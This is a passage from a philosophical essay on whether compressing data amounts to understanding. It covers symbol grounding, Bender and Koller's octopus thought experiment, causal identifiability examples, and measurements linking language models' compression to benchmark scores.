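Someone who adds with Levesque's pamphlet uses a short, general method correctly but may not know that the marks stand for numbers. Neither reliance on lookup nor a lack of compression explains this missing knowledge. Critics make the same complaint when they say that systems that learn only from text lack grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol to the thing in the world it stands for.

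### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

In the Chinese Room, the thought experiment that Levesque was answering, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a set of English rules for replying to Chinese messages. He follows the rules so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the replies. But he can't tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from "meaningless squiggles", so he concludes that a computer can't come to understand Chinese just by running a program.

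The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies, of which two matter most here. According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would then contain a second system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't, a possibility he can't rule out by introspection.

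According to the robot reply, a computer inside a robot could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers, because it would have cameras to detect them and arms to pick them up. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. He is right about the man, but in the robot, unlike the original room, the incoming symbols depend on what is in front of the camera.

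In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad narrowed the problem from understanding, which was Searle's concern, to how the symbols inside a system could mean anything without a person to interpret them (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language using just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words. His solution was to connect some symbols to the senses, using copies of the patterns that objects make on the sense organs and detectors for the features that distinguish one category of object from another.

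### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) updated the problem for language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

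Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do with similar messages. Later a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and understanding as recovering the intention from the expression. They argue that no amount of text is enough to learn this relation, because the intentions concern things outside language.

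They argue that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to and will therefore be found out. When they described the bear emergency to GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models have weakened the claim that the octopus will be found out. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models often gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, and in their own version of the thought experiment the octopus may never be found out. One reason the models do better than the original octopus is that their training text includes many explanations of ropes, weapons and bears, which A and B never sent each other.

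However, good answers don't refute the first claim. Bender and Koller consider models that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any example translations. They write that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, but it means that hardly any skill with text could count against their claim. They need an argument that still works when the octopus never makes a mistake, and code length provides one.

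### Renaming the winds

Suppose a lighthouse keeper records the wind every hour as N, E, S or W. From one hour to the next, it stays the same with probability 0.7, shifts a quarter turn either way with probability 0.14 each, and reverses with probability 0.02. A predictor with these probabilities needs an average of

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.28 × 2.837 + 0.02 × 5.644 ≈ 1.27 bits

per entry, so 1,000 entries take about 1,270 bits, compared with 2,000 for the raw log.

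If we now replace every N in the log with E, every E with S, every S with W and every W with N, and switch the predictor's labels in the same way, the predictor gives each entry the same probability as before, and the log still takes about 1,270 bits. We could instead keep the old predictor and add a note stating the renaming. There are only 24 ways to assign four labels to four winds, so the note takes at most 5 bits, however long the log is. E now refers to the north wind instead of the east wind, but the achievable code length is the same, so code length doesn't determine what E refers to.

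The same is true of a whole language. Stating an arbitrary renaming of 50,000 words takes log₂(50,000!) ≈ 708,000 bits, or about 89 kilobytes, less than 0.1% of the size of the record-holding Hutter Prize entry. A network that starts training with no information about any word wouldn't need even that much, because the choice of labels makes no difference to its training.

The log still contains some information about what its labels refer to, because renaming the labels preserves the patterns in which they occur. Winds rarely reverse, so a reader who knows that the log is about winds and how winds behave can work out that N and S are opposites, as are E and W. That leaves 8 of the 24 possible assignments of labels to directions, because rotating or flipping a compass keeps opposite directions opposite. The patterns have then supplied about 1.6 of the 4.6 bits needed to pick out the right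 assignment. If the reader also knew that the wind in that place usually shifted clockwise, four assignments would remain. Knowing that west winds were the most common there would leave only one.

But the reader had to know that the log was about winds. A shepherd who recorded which of four fields a flock was in could produce a log with exactly the same patterns, if the fields lay in a ring and the sheep moved with the same probabilities. A reader couldn't tell from the log alone whether it recorded winds or sheep. If understanding a text includes knowing what it is about, then even a perfect description of its patterns isn't enough. A defender of the identity claim can ask for more data, as with π, and include what the keeper sees from the window, but then the claim is no longer about text alone.

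### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such thing can exist. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one that sprouted wings and flew a letter to its destination, because they know that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, these relations to payment, letters and delivery make up most of the meaning of "postage stamp". Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's conceptual role. On this view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", much as people who have never heard of H₂O lack part of the meaning of "water".

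Renaming doesn't undermine this view, because it leaves every word's role unchanged. If the view is right, a predictor could learn a great deal of what words mean from text. Piantadosi and Hill add that the only way to tell whether it has done so is to examine how its internal states relate to one another, not its training data or objective.

The theory works well for stamps and justice but less well for the two logs, where "north wind" and "top field" have the same role but different meanings. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that such coincidences are rare in a real language, where words for winds are also connected with words for sails, kites and washing lines. These extra connections do make a second interpretation less likely to fit, but the octopus could learn all of them without being able to pick out a coconut, because they are still connections between words. One can instead include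 perception and action in a word's role, as Piantadosi and Hill allow for some concepts, but then text doesn't supply the whole role.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Matching words to pictures without captions

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which photographs. They think it would be ridiculous to expect this model to count the jumping dogs in a picture, because the information it needs isn't in the training data. The wind log suggests that some of that information might be there, because if words and pictures have similar enough structures, the structures alone may narrow down which words go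 with which pictures.

Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard had already compared 12 text-only models with 14 image-only models in 2023, and found that the two groups arranged their representations in similar ways, more so as the models got larger. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) then carried out the first feasibility study of matching text and image representations without any captioned images, and managed to classify some images this way.

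Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, made the matching much more reliable. They used seven image encoders and three text encoders, which turn each photograph or sentence into a list of numbers, the coordinates of a point. They split a standard set of captioned photographs in half and took the photographs from one half and the captions from the other, about 41,000 of each, so that no photograph had its own caption in the data. A program then searched for a rotation that lined up the image points with the text points.

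The researchers tested the result on new photographs by counting how many captions the program ranked above the correct one. An alignment failed if, on average, more than 5% of the captions ranked higher; chance would be 50%. When the program aligned each image encoder with each text encoder separately, 68 of 105 attempts failed. The researchers then combined all the image encoders into one space and all the text encoders into another before searching for an alignment. None of the 105 failed, and on average only about 1% of captions ranked above the correct one. Accuracy at naming the contents of images in ten other datasets rose from 10.9% to 19.6%; random guessing would score about 3%.

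So Bender and Koller were wrong to think that unpaired text and photographs contain no information about which words go with which things. The experiment was an easy case, though, because the sentences were captions for the same kind of photographs. The result also doesn't show that Bender and Koller's octopus could learn what words refer to, because it had no photographs. Yin and colleagues also warn that the quantity the search is designed to maximise can be high even when the matches are wrong, so the problem of renaming arises in practice.

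### Colour in models that have never seen it

Colour is a good test of how much perceptual structure text alone can supply, because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. Piantadosi and Hill, as well as Coelho Mollo and Millière, cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical screen codes. GPT-3 could then supply codes for other colour words. It may have recalled some of these codes, since many web pages list them beside colour names. But GPT-3 also learned directions such as "left" and "north" on a small grid made of text, and it could still apply them when the researchers rotated the grid.

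In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined the internal states of five text-only models and one also trained on images. They used about 30,000 colour descriptions in 11 languages, ranging from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". For each layer, they measured how closely the similarity between the states produced by two descriptions matched how similar the described colours look to people. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were highest in the early to middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. The models' arrangements of colours in different languages matched one another better, at 0.15 to 0.7.

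Yet simple classifiers that used these internal states sorted colours with 96.7% accuracy at the layers that best matched human perception. Loyola and colleagues conclude that text-only models learn how languages organise colour more than how people see it. The scores may also have been low because a good representation of "shark skin" should resemble representations of other things to do with sharks as well as other greys. The classifiers show that the models do contain information about colour, even if it doesn't dominate the similarities between their representations.

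Pictures seem to add something to what models learn from text. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports that, of sixteen networks, CLIP, which learns from captioned images, came closest to people's fine-grained judgements of colour similarity. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes a study in which text-only models' ratings of words agreed best with people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and fell short on sensory and motor ones. So text carries some of the structure of perception, but less than people have.

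### Reference at second hand

Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, and nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people talk about both. One explanation is that they belong to a community whose use of these words goes back to the things themselves. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes how Mandelkern and Linzen extend this idea to language models. People used the words in a model's training text to refer to things, and the model may inherit that reference. On this account, the two logs differ because in one of them a keeper wrote N after looking at a weather vane, so it refers to the north wind.

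On this account, a model's words refer because of their history of use, regardless of how well the model compresses. A program that unzips the keeper's log prints words with the same history. A critic can also object that people who learn about uranium at second hand already know from their own experience what words like "metal" and "ill" refer to, whereas a text-only model learns everything at second hand. And a history of use may not settle what a word means on a given occasion. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that the same expression can mean different things on different occasions, so interpreting it depends on a speaker's intentions, which language models lack.

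Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a history of use is not enough for reference. Nor is the right structure, because one can always find some mapping between two sets of things. In their view, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions: it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and a process such as evolution or training selected it because it carries that information.

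They think language models can meet the first condition because the world influences what people write. The second is harder to meet, since training on text rewards a model only for predicting the next token. But developers usually then train the model further on human ratings, and the raters favour true answers. Its success then depends partly on the facts, so this training can select internal states for the information they carry about the world.

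The weak point is that raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so the training may select states that track the raters' opinions. This matters less when the raters check the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about prediction alone, which is what code length measures. They find reference most plausible there in formal domains such as board games. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

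They may be right, but they don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding would then achieve. Grounding may be necessary for some kinds of understanding, but it can't be sufficient. A thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature, as its makers intended, yet the thermometer doesn't understand or compress anything. The octopus compresses messages extremely well and, if its critics are right, refers to nothing. A system could therefore have either reference or compression without the other.

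### Cameras, microphones and robots

A model trained on captioned photographs can learn what coconuts look like and pick one out, which the octopus couldn't do. Bender and Koller accept that such data can teach a model about meaning. Renaming the words in the captions would still not change the code length, but it would no longer cause confusion, because the new word for coconuts would appear with pictures of coconuts. Sound recordings could connect words such as "thunder" to the world in the same way.

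The same problem then arises for the pictures. Suppose someone mirrors every photograph in the training set but leaves the captions unchanged. The photographs compress as well as before, apart from a short note recording the mirroring, but the model learns to use "left" for things on the right, and nothing in its data can reveal the mistake.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person senses and does. A model that learned to predict recordings from millions of people would connect words with sights, sounds and movements. But like a model trained on text, it would still be learning from data that others had gathered. They conclude that a system's states can refer without images or a body, and that having these doesn't guarantee that they do.

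A robot can make mistakes that matter to its task. If its training images were mirrored, it would reach to the left for a cup on the right, and a few misses would correct it. The missing information is only one bit, but the robot gets it by acting. In their 2026 blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that it isn't enough to connect a language model to a robot whose movements a separate system controls. They are more interested in models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, body positions and movements together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot succeed, and success depends on the actual cup, regardless of what anyone has written about it.

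The complaint that a system has only symbols, with no connection to the things they stand for, doesn't apply to a robot like this, but the narrower objection about code length still does. Renaming or mirroring the data changes what a system's states correspond to without changing how far the data can be compressed, so a compression score alone can't show that those states refer to the right things, or to anything. This refutes the sufficiency claim for any kind of understanding that includes reference. A defender can restrict the claim to understanding how things are related, because renaming preserves those relations. The evidential claim is much less affected, because the text used to test models almost always has a normal connection to the world.

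### Reference and conscious experience

Searle would not accept that the robot understands, because he thinks understanding is connected with consciousness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out, people who reject this connection can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be conscious without understanding language.

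Colour shows that a word can refer to something the speaker has never experienced. Someone blind from birth can talk about red, know that it is more like orange than green, and sort socks with a device that reads out their colours. They don't know what it is like to see red, but their word must refer to the same colour as everyone else's, at least, because otherwise they couldn't ask what red looks like.

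## The explanation objection: predicting that without understanding why

A system may use words that refer to the right things, and predict those things accurately, without knowing why they happen. Sailors used to predict storms by watching for a falling barometer. A sailor could do this as well as anyone on board and still misunderstand what causes storms, for example by believing that he could prevent one by jamming the needle.

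Many philosophers hold that to understand why something happens, a person has to grasp an explanation of it, or at least what it depends on. If they are right, a short description of past events may not be enough to understand why they happened.

### What grasping an explanation involves

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, argues that a person understands a phenomenon scientifically if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Creationists who think that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year may grasp that explanation, but they don't understand the canyon, because the explanation is false. Grasping an explanation also takes more than knowing it. Someone might know Newton's laws and hear from a reliable source that Kepler's laws follow from them, but not see how. Strevens says this person doesn't understand Kepler's laws, even though their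 description of the planets' motion is about as compact as Newton's.

Philosophers disagree about what understanding why requires beyond prediction. Suppose a gardener has learned that an iron gate rusted because damp air reached the bare metal. Stephen Grimm argues in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* (2014) that what people understand are the causal relationships themselves. The gardener must therefore be able to anticipate how changing one thing would change another, for instance that a coat of paint would have protected the gate. Alison Hills requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "cognitive control" over the connection between a fact and the reason for it. The gardener should be able to give the explanation in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a bicycle left out in the rain.

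Henk de Regt holds that understanding requires the ability to use a theory. A chemist who understands rust should see, without calculating anything, that an iron gate would rust faster by the sea. Kareem Khalifa denies that understanding requires any special ability. On his view, someone who understands why the gate rusts must know the explanation as a scientist would, after comparing it with rival explanations and ruling out the bad ones.

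In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that grasping something is being able to recognise it. His example is a block sliding down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, the slope pushes back at right angles to its surface, and together the two forces move the block along the slope. Students find the second force puzzling because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. Some learn by rote where to draw the arrow for this force, and then get every exam question about slopes right. Strevens thinks they still don't fully understand why the block slides.

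Such a student predicts well on familiar problems, so a test of understanding has to ask about something else. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, understanding consists of knowing how things depend on one another, and people show it by correctly answering questions about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different.

### Deutsch's oracle and Chomsky's apple

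The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) that even perfect prediction isn't explanation. He imagines that aliens give us an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. If engineers gave it the design of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but it couldn't tell them how to prevent the explosion, and it couldn't have designed the ship. To prevent the explosion, the engineers would need to understand why it happens. Deutsch adds that we already have such an oracle in the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment to anyone who carries it out.

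Deutsch's argument is convincing about the engineers, who have a predictor but don't understand rockets, and less convincing about the oracle. If the oracle works by running a short program that covers every possible experiment, the program presumably contains the laws of physics in some form, even though the aliens haven't provided a way to read them. The engineers would also learn a great deal by submitting a thousand slightly different designs, because the oracle can predict the effect of any change, which is much more than most predictors can do.

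In March 2023, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull applied a similar objection to language models in a *New York Times* essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. Suppose you are holding an apple. "The apple will fall if you open your hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, because of gravity, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They argued that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict, but can't identify what could and could not be the case.

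This is out of date as a claim about what language models can write. Current models readily answer questions about apples without gravity, and about much less familiar situations, though their answers don't show that compression alone produced them. The essay also said such programs can memorise without limit, but Morris and colleagues later found a limit. The essay's underlying point, that a good predictor needn't be able to explain, is easier to assess in a case small enough to calculate.

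### Two lights

A machine has two lights, X and Y. Every minute, X is either on or off with equal probability, and Y copies X but gets it wrong 10% of the time. An observer records whether each light is on every minute. Encoding X takes one bit. Encoding Y once X is known takes an average of 0.469 bits, as it did for the predictor that was right 900 times out of 1,000. Each pair therefore takes an average of 1.469 bits, and no code can have a lower average.

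Now suppose the machine works the other way round, so that Y is random and X copies it with 10% errors. The lights still agree 90% of the time, and each is still on half the time. The log looks the same and takes the same number of bits. The two models are also equally long, since each consists of a fair coin, an error rate and a statement of which light copies which.

Both lights might instead copy a hidden coin, each with an error rate of about 5.3%, which again makes them disagree 10% of the time. The three machines behave differently only when someone interferes with them.

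| | Y copies X | X copies Y | Both copy a hidden coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per pair | 1.469 | 1.469 | 1.469 |
| Chance that X is on when Y happens to be on | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that X is on after someone switches Y on | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that Y is on after someone switches X on | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who wants X to come on but can reach only Y needs to know which machine this is, and they can't find out from the log. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) makes the same point about methods that choose the model under which the data were most probable. Those methods choose the model with the lowest log loss, but here the models have equal log loss.

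Philosophers use the example of a flagpole and its shadow to show that deriving a fact doesn't always explain it, contrary to Carl Hempel's view that to explain something is to derive it from laws and particular facts. If a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, we can derive that the shadow is about 17.3 metres long. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. Both derivations are valid and use the same geometry, but only the first explains its conclusion. Sawing a metre off the pole would shorten the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a torch on its tip wouldn't change the pole's height. Description length doesn't capture this difference, because either length can be calculated from the other and the sun's angle, so a code needs to store only one of them.

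The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a tower that someone built to a certain height so that its shadow would reach a certain spot. Here the shadow does seem to explain the height. But as Wilkenfeld points out, one can say instead that the builder's intention explains the height, so the explanation again runs from cause to effect.

### How much a perfect predictor can leave open

With the lights, the missing information is less than two bits. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) shows that it can be far larger. One of its constructions works like a building with a mains supply, 100 relays and 100 lamps. The mains is on half the time, at random. Every relay closes when the mains is on, and each lamp lights only if the mains is on and all the relays connected to it are closed. Each relay may or may not be wired to each lamp, so there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible wires.

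Anyone who watches the building sees everything on or everything off. They can encode each observation of all 201 parts in a single bit, using the rule that every part is on exactly when the mains is on. But to say which lamps would go out if someone opened the 37th relay, they would need to know the wiring, which can take 10,000 bits to describe. Emadi proves that if the wiring is random, no method based only on observation can recover all the answers with a probability above 1 in 2^10,000, however long the observation lasts. Opening each relay in turn would give all the answers in 100 experiments.

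Most systems leave something open, though usually less than these do. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that for almost all causal models, observations alone don't determine what would happen if someone intervened.

### Adding experiments to the data

A defender of the compression view can ask for data that include experiments. Suppose light X copies light Y, and someone switches Y on 20 times and records X. A code based on the right model uses 0.469 bits for each result, while a code based on the model in which Y copies X uses a full bit. After 20 experiments the right model has saved nearly 11 bits, far more than are needed to state which light copies which. The data must also mark which entries somebody set by hand.

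Language models learn from many records of this kind, because people write up clinical trials, repairs and accidents. A model trained on them has evidence about causes that someone who only watches the lights doesn't have. But the model could also learn to repeat what people say about well-known causes without being able to work out new ones. Emadi notes that language models' causal reasoning has been uneven on recent benchmarks.

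Experiments, too, leave some questions open. Suppose that half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep ill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. A trial that records only who took the drug and who recovered can't distinguish these possibilities, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Yet a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case, but not in the second. Emadi shows that a gap of this kind can remain even after every experiment that fixes some of the variables, and that in some systems the gap grows with the square of the number of variables.

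Compression may also reveal causes when nobody has done an experiment, provided that the data come from several places. Imagine ten factories with the same pair of lights. In all of them Y copies X with 10% errors, but X is on 50% of the time in one factory, 80% in another, and so on. A code that goes from X to Y needs ten frequencies and one error rate, or 11 numbers. A code that goes from Y to X has to state, for each factory, how often Y is on, how often X is on when Y is, and how often X is on when Y isn't. That makes 30 numbers. At ten bits each, the code that follows the true direction saves 190 bits. (The backward code could calculate its numbers from the 11, but then it would contain the forward rule.)

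*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) proves that some codes favour causal structure for this reason, and suggests that something similar may happen in language models. The causal direction it defines is a property of the program that compression selects, and depends on the choice of code. The paper also points out that log loss ignores the model's length, so a network that stored the copying rule once and a network that learned it separately for each factory could have the same loss.

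### When the true direction is shorter

Sometimes even data from one place favour the true direction. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) provides the theory behind this. Under the condition, the length of the shortest description of several observations equals the sum of the lengths of the shortest descriptions of each one given its direct causes. For a cause x and its effect y, this gives the formula from Sutskever's talk, K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to a comparatively small term. But that formula holds for any two strings, in either order, so the condition alone isn't enough to distinguish a cause from its effect.

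To get further, Janzing and Schölkopf add a postulate about the processes that produce the data. It says that the process generating the cause and the mechanism turning it into the effect share no information. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, illustrate this with the altitudes and temperatures of cities. The rule by which altitude affects temperature doesn't depend on which cities one picks. Lifting a city into the air would cool it, but turning on the heating in every house wouldn't change its altitude. If the postulate holds, describing the cause and then the mechanism takes no more bits than describing the effect and then working backwards:

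K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect|cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause|effect)), up to a constant.

Here P(cause) stands for the probabilities of the cause's possible values, and P(effect|cause) for the probabilities of the effect's values given the cause.

One of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples is like a switch that affects a meter. The switch is on half the time, and the meter's readings follow a bell curve that moves up when the switch is on. A description that goes from the switch to the meter needs three numbers: the midpoint between the two curves, the distance between them and their width. A description that goes from the meter to the switch needs the same three numbers for the meter's two-humped pattern of readings, plus two more for the probability that the switch is on at each reading. The last two repeat information in the first three. At 20 bits per number, the forward description takes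 60 bits and the backward one takes 100. If someone chose the last two numbers independently, the readings would no longer form two bell curves.

The same method can't decide which of the two lights copies the other. In either direction, the description consists of a fair coin and a 10% error rate, and neither part repeats anything in the other, so both directions satisfy the postulate equally well. The tie would break if Y copied X and X were on 70% of the time. The forward description would then need only that figure and the error rate, while the backward description would need three numbers: Y is on 66% of the time, and X is on about 95% of the time when Y is on and 21% when Y is off. But if Y also made more mistakes when X was on than when it was off, both directions would need three numbers, and most of the forward description's advantage would be gone.

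Marx and Vreeken report that methods based on this idea are among the best available for telling cause from effect without experiments. That is good evidence that the postulate often holds, but it is an assumption about the world that the definition of compression does not imply. The saving is also small. They prove that, on average, the data take the same number of bits in both directions, so the whole difference lies in the length of the model. In the meter example, the saving stays at 40 bits however many readings there are, and training a network only to reduce log loss does not directly reward finding it.

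### Understanding without causes

Wilkenfeld doubts that causes are as central to understanding as this discussion suggests. Nothing causes a mathematical truth to be true, so if understanding always required knowledge of causes, nobody would understand mathematics.

He thinks people can understand even some events mainly through their effects. While writing his paper, he couldn't remember who Archduke Franz Ferdinand was or who had killed him, but he knew that the assassination started the First World War. From this he worked out that the killers were probably foreigners and that the victim was important, and both guesses were right.

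On his account, causal knowledge is one kind of compressed knowledge. It is usually valuable because it is general, so a person can remember what sort of cause has what sort of effect and work out many particular cases. Compression also explains why people leave some causes out. Strevens holds that a good explanation of an event omits whatever made no difference to it, so an explanation of Rasputin's death by drowning mentions the river but not the poison he had survived. Wilkenfeld observes that such details would take up room in memory without helping anyone generate useful information. (A lossless code for the historical record would have to keep them.)

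Wilkenfeld is willing to agree that understanding *why* an event happened means knowing its causes, but he thinks this is only a fact about the word "why". If people asked "schwhy" something happened, meaning how it related to apple carts, only facts about apple carts would answer them.

Wilkenfeld is right about mathematics, and Grimm's account allows for it by including non-causal dependence. The comparison with apple carts is less fair. People who want to cure a disease or repair a machine have to know what would happen if they changed something, whatever word they use to ask about it. Wilkenfeld's argument also doesn't help with the two lights. His definition gives the right verdict there, but only because it requires an accurate representation that generates useful information, and someone who is wrong about which light copies which will give wrong answers about the switches. The length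 of the representation makes no difference to that verdict.

### Equal compression, unequal understanding

Suppose Y copies X, and two engineers have studied the same log. The first believes that Y copies X, and the second believes that X copies Y. Their descriptions are equally short and predict the log equally well, but only the first engineer understands why Y comes on. This would be impossible if understanding why were the same state as having a compressed description of what one has observed, so the identity claim is false in that form. A defender can instead require a compressed description of the answers to every "what if" question. That version is consistent with the example, but it is a claim about far more than compressing data.

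The sufficiency claim also fails when the data are only observations. Its defenders can usually answer a counterexample by demanding more compression, but they can't here, because 1.469 bits per pair is already the minimum. If the data include enough experiments, a compressor has to get the causal direction right to reach the minimum, so this example no longer refutes the claim. The claim would still fail in the drug example if understanding includes knowing what would have happened to a particular patient.

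The evidential claim is much easier to defend. A description that stays short across many factories, or across both observations and experiments, is more likely to match the true causes than one that fits a single log. The evidence is stronger when the data are more varied. Watching the building with the relays and lamps provides almost no evidence about causes, because the simplest possible rule predicts everything that happens there until somebody touches a relay.

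## Whether better compressors are more capable: the measurements

According to the evidential claim, better compressors are more likely to understand. Researchers can test this by measuring how well many systems compress and checking whether the better compressors are also better at tasks such as answering exam questions and writing programs. These abilities are among the usual signs of understanding, though they aren't the same as understanding.

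### A text model on pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested how well Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, could compress images and audio. They converted a gigabyte of small greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech into strings of characters for the model to predict. Chinchilla reduced the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced them to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Random data didn't shrink, as expected. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

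For comparison, the researchers trained a small network with 3.2 million parameters on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia.

| | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Small network | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

The small network more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, so Chinchilla must have learned something much more general. Its predictions also improve as it reads a single patch or clip. But it received the speech in pieces lasting a fraction of a second, too short for most words. It could have got these results without recognising any words or objects, because neighbouring pixels tend to be about equally bright, and a model that quickly adapts to this will save a lot of bits.

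Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. It saves about 0.1 gigabytes more than PNG on each gigabyte of images, so it would have to compress about 1,300 gigabytes of them before its parameters and the compressed images together took up less space than the PNG files. On one gigabyte of Wikipedia, the small network easily has the shortest two-part code in the table, although it is useless for anything else. A defender of the compression view can fairly reply that Chinchilla's size should be spread over everything it can compress, but then its result on any one file is little evidence of how much it understands.

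Li and colleagues went further in *Understanding Is Compression*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, by training models on the kind of data the models would compress. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reduced a collection of audiobook recordings to about 22% of its original size. After extra training on 64 megabytes of similar recordings, it reached about 16%, roughly half the size of the FLAC version. Extra training on legal texts improved its compression ratio for such texts by 38%, and a model trained on images achieved more than twice the compression ratios of the usual image formats. None of these figures includes the size of the model.

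However, Li and colleagues varied the training data and did not test understanding separately. The audio model again worked on pieces too short to contain most words, and nobody tested whether it could identify what the readers were saying.

### Bits per character and test scores

In a separate test, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 base models, which are trained only to predict text. Because models split text into tokens differently, the researchers measured each model's log loss per character. They used about 100 million characters each of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. They tested the 19 general-purpose models in every area and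 the specialised ones only in their own.

Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. The correlation between average score and average bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a straight line. Scores were typically about 3 percentage points off the line, and rewording the questions can change a score by at least that much.

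The correlation between compression and test scores depends on how well the text matches the test. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or common sense scores with compression of code. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. Code length on a given kind of text therefore seems to be evidence of the particular abilities that help with that kind of text. This fits the earlier calculation about death caps, where a fact that rarely came up had almost no effect on the total.

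Some of these benchmarks aren't very independent of code length. On MMLU, the model wasn't shown the options, and its answer was whichever one it assigned the highest probability. This is close to measuring log loss on the answer, so a correlation is not surprising. The coding tests are more convincing because the model has to write a working program, and the correlation was at least as strong there.

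The researchers left three Qwen models out of the mathematics results because the models' training data appeared to include some of the test questions. These models generally scored higher than their code length predicted. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it means the straight line describes only models that weren't trained on the test questions.

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation, partly because many base models fail tests for trivial reasons. On one benchmark, the researchers could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. After they briefly trained every model to answer in the right format, using fewer than 5,000 examples, that number fell to one. They also added tests of repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs in several languages.

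The relation came back, but as a curve. The correlation was −0.956 between bits per character and the *logarithm* of the score:

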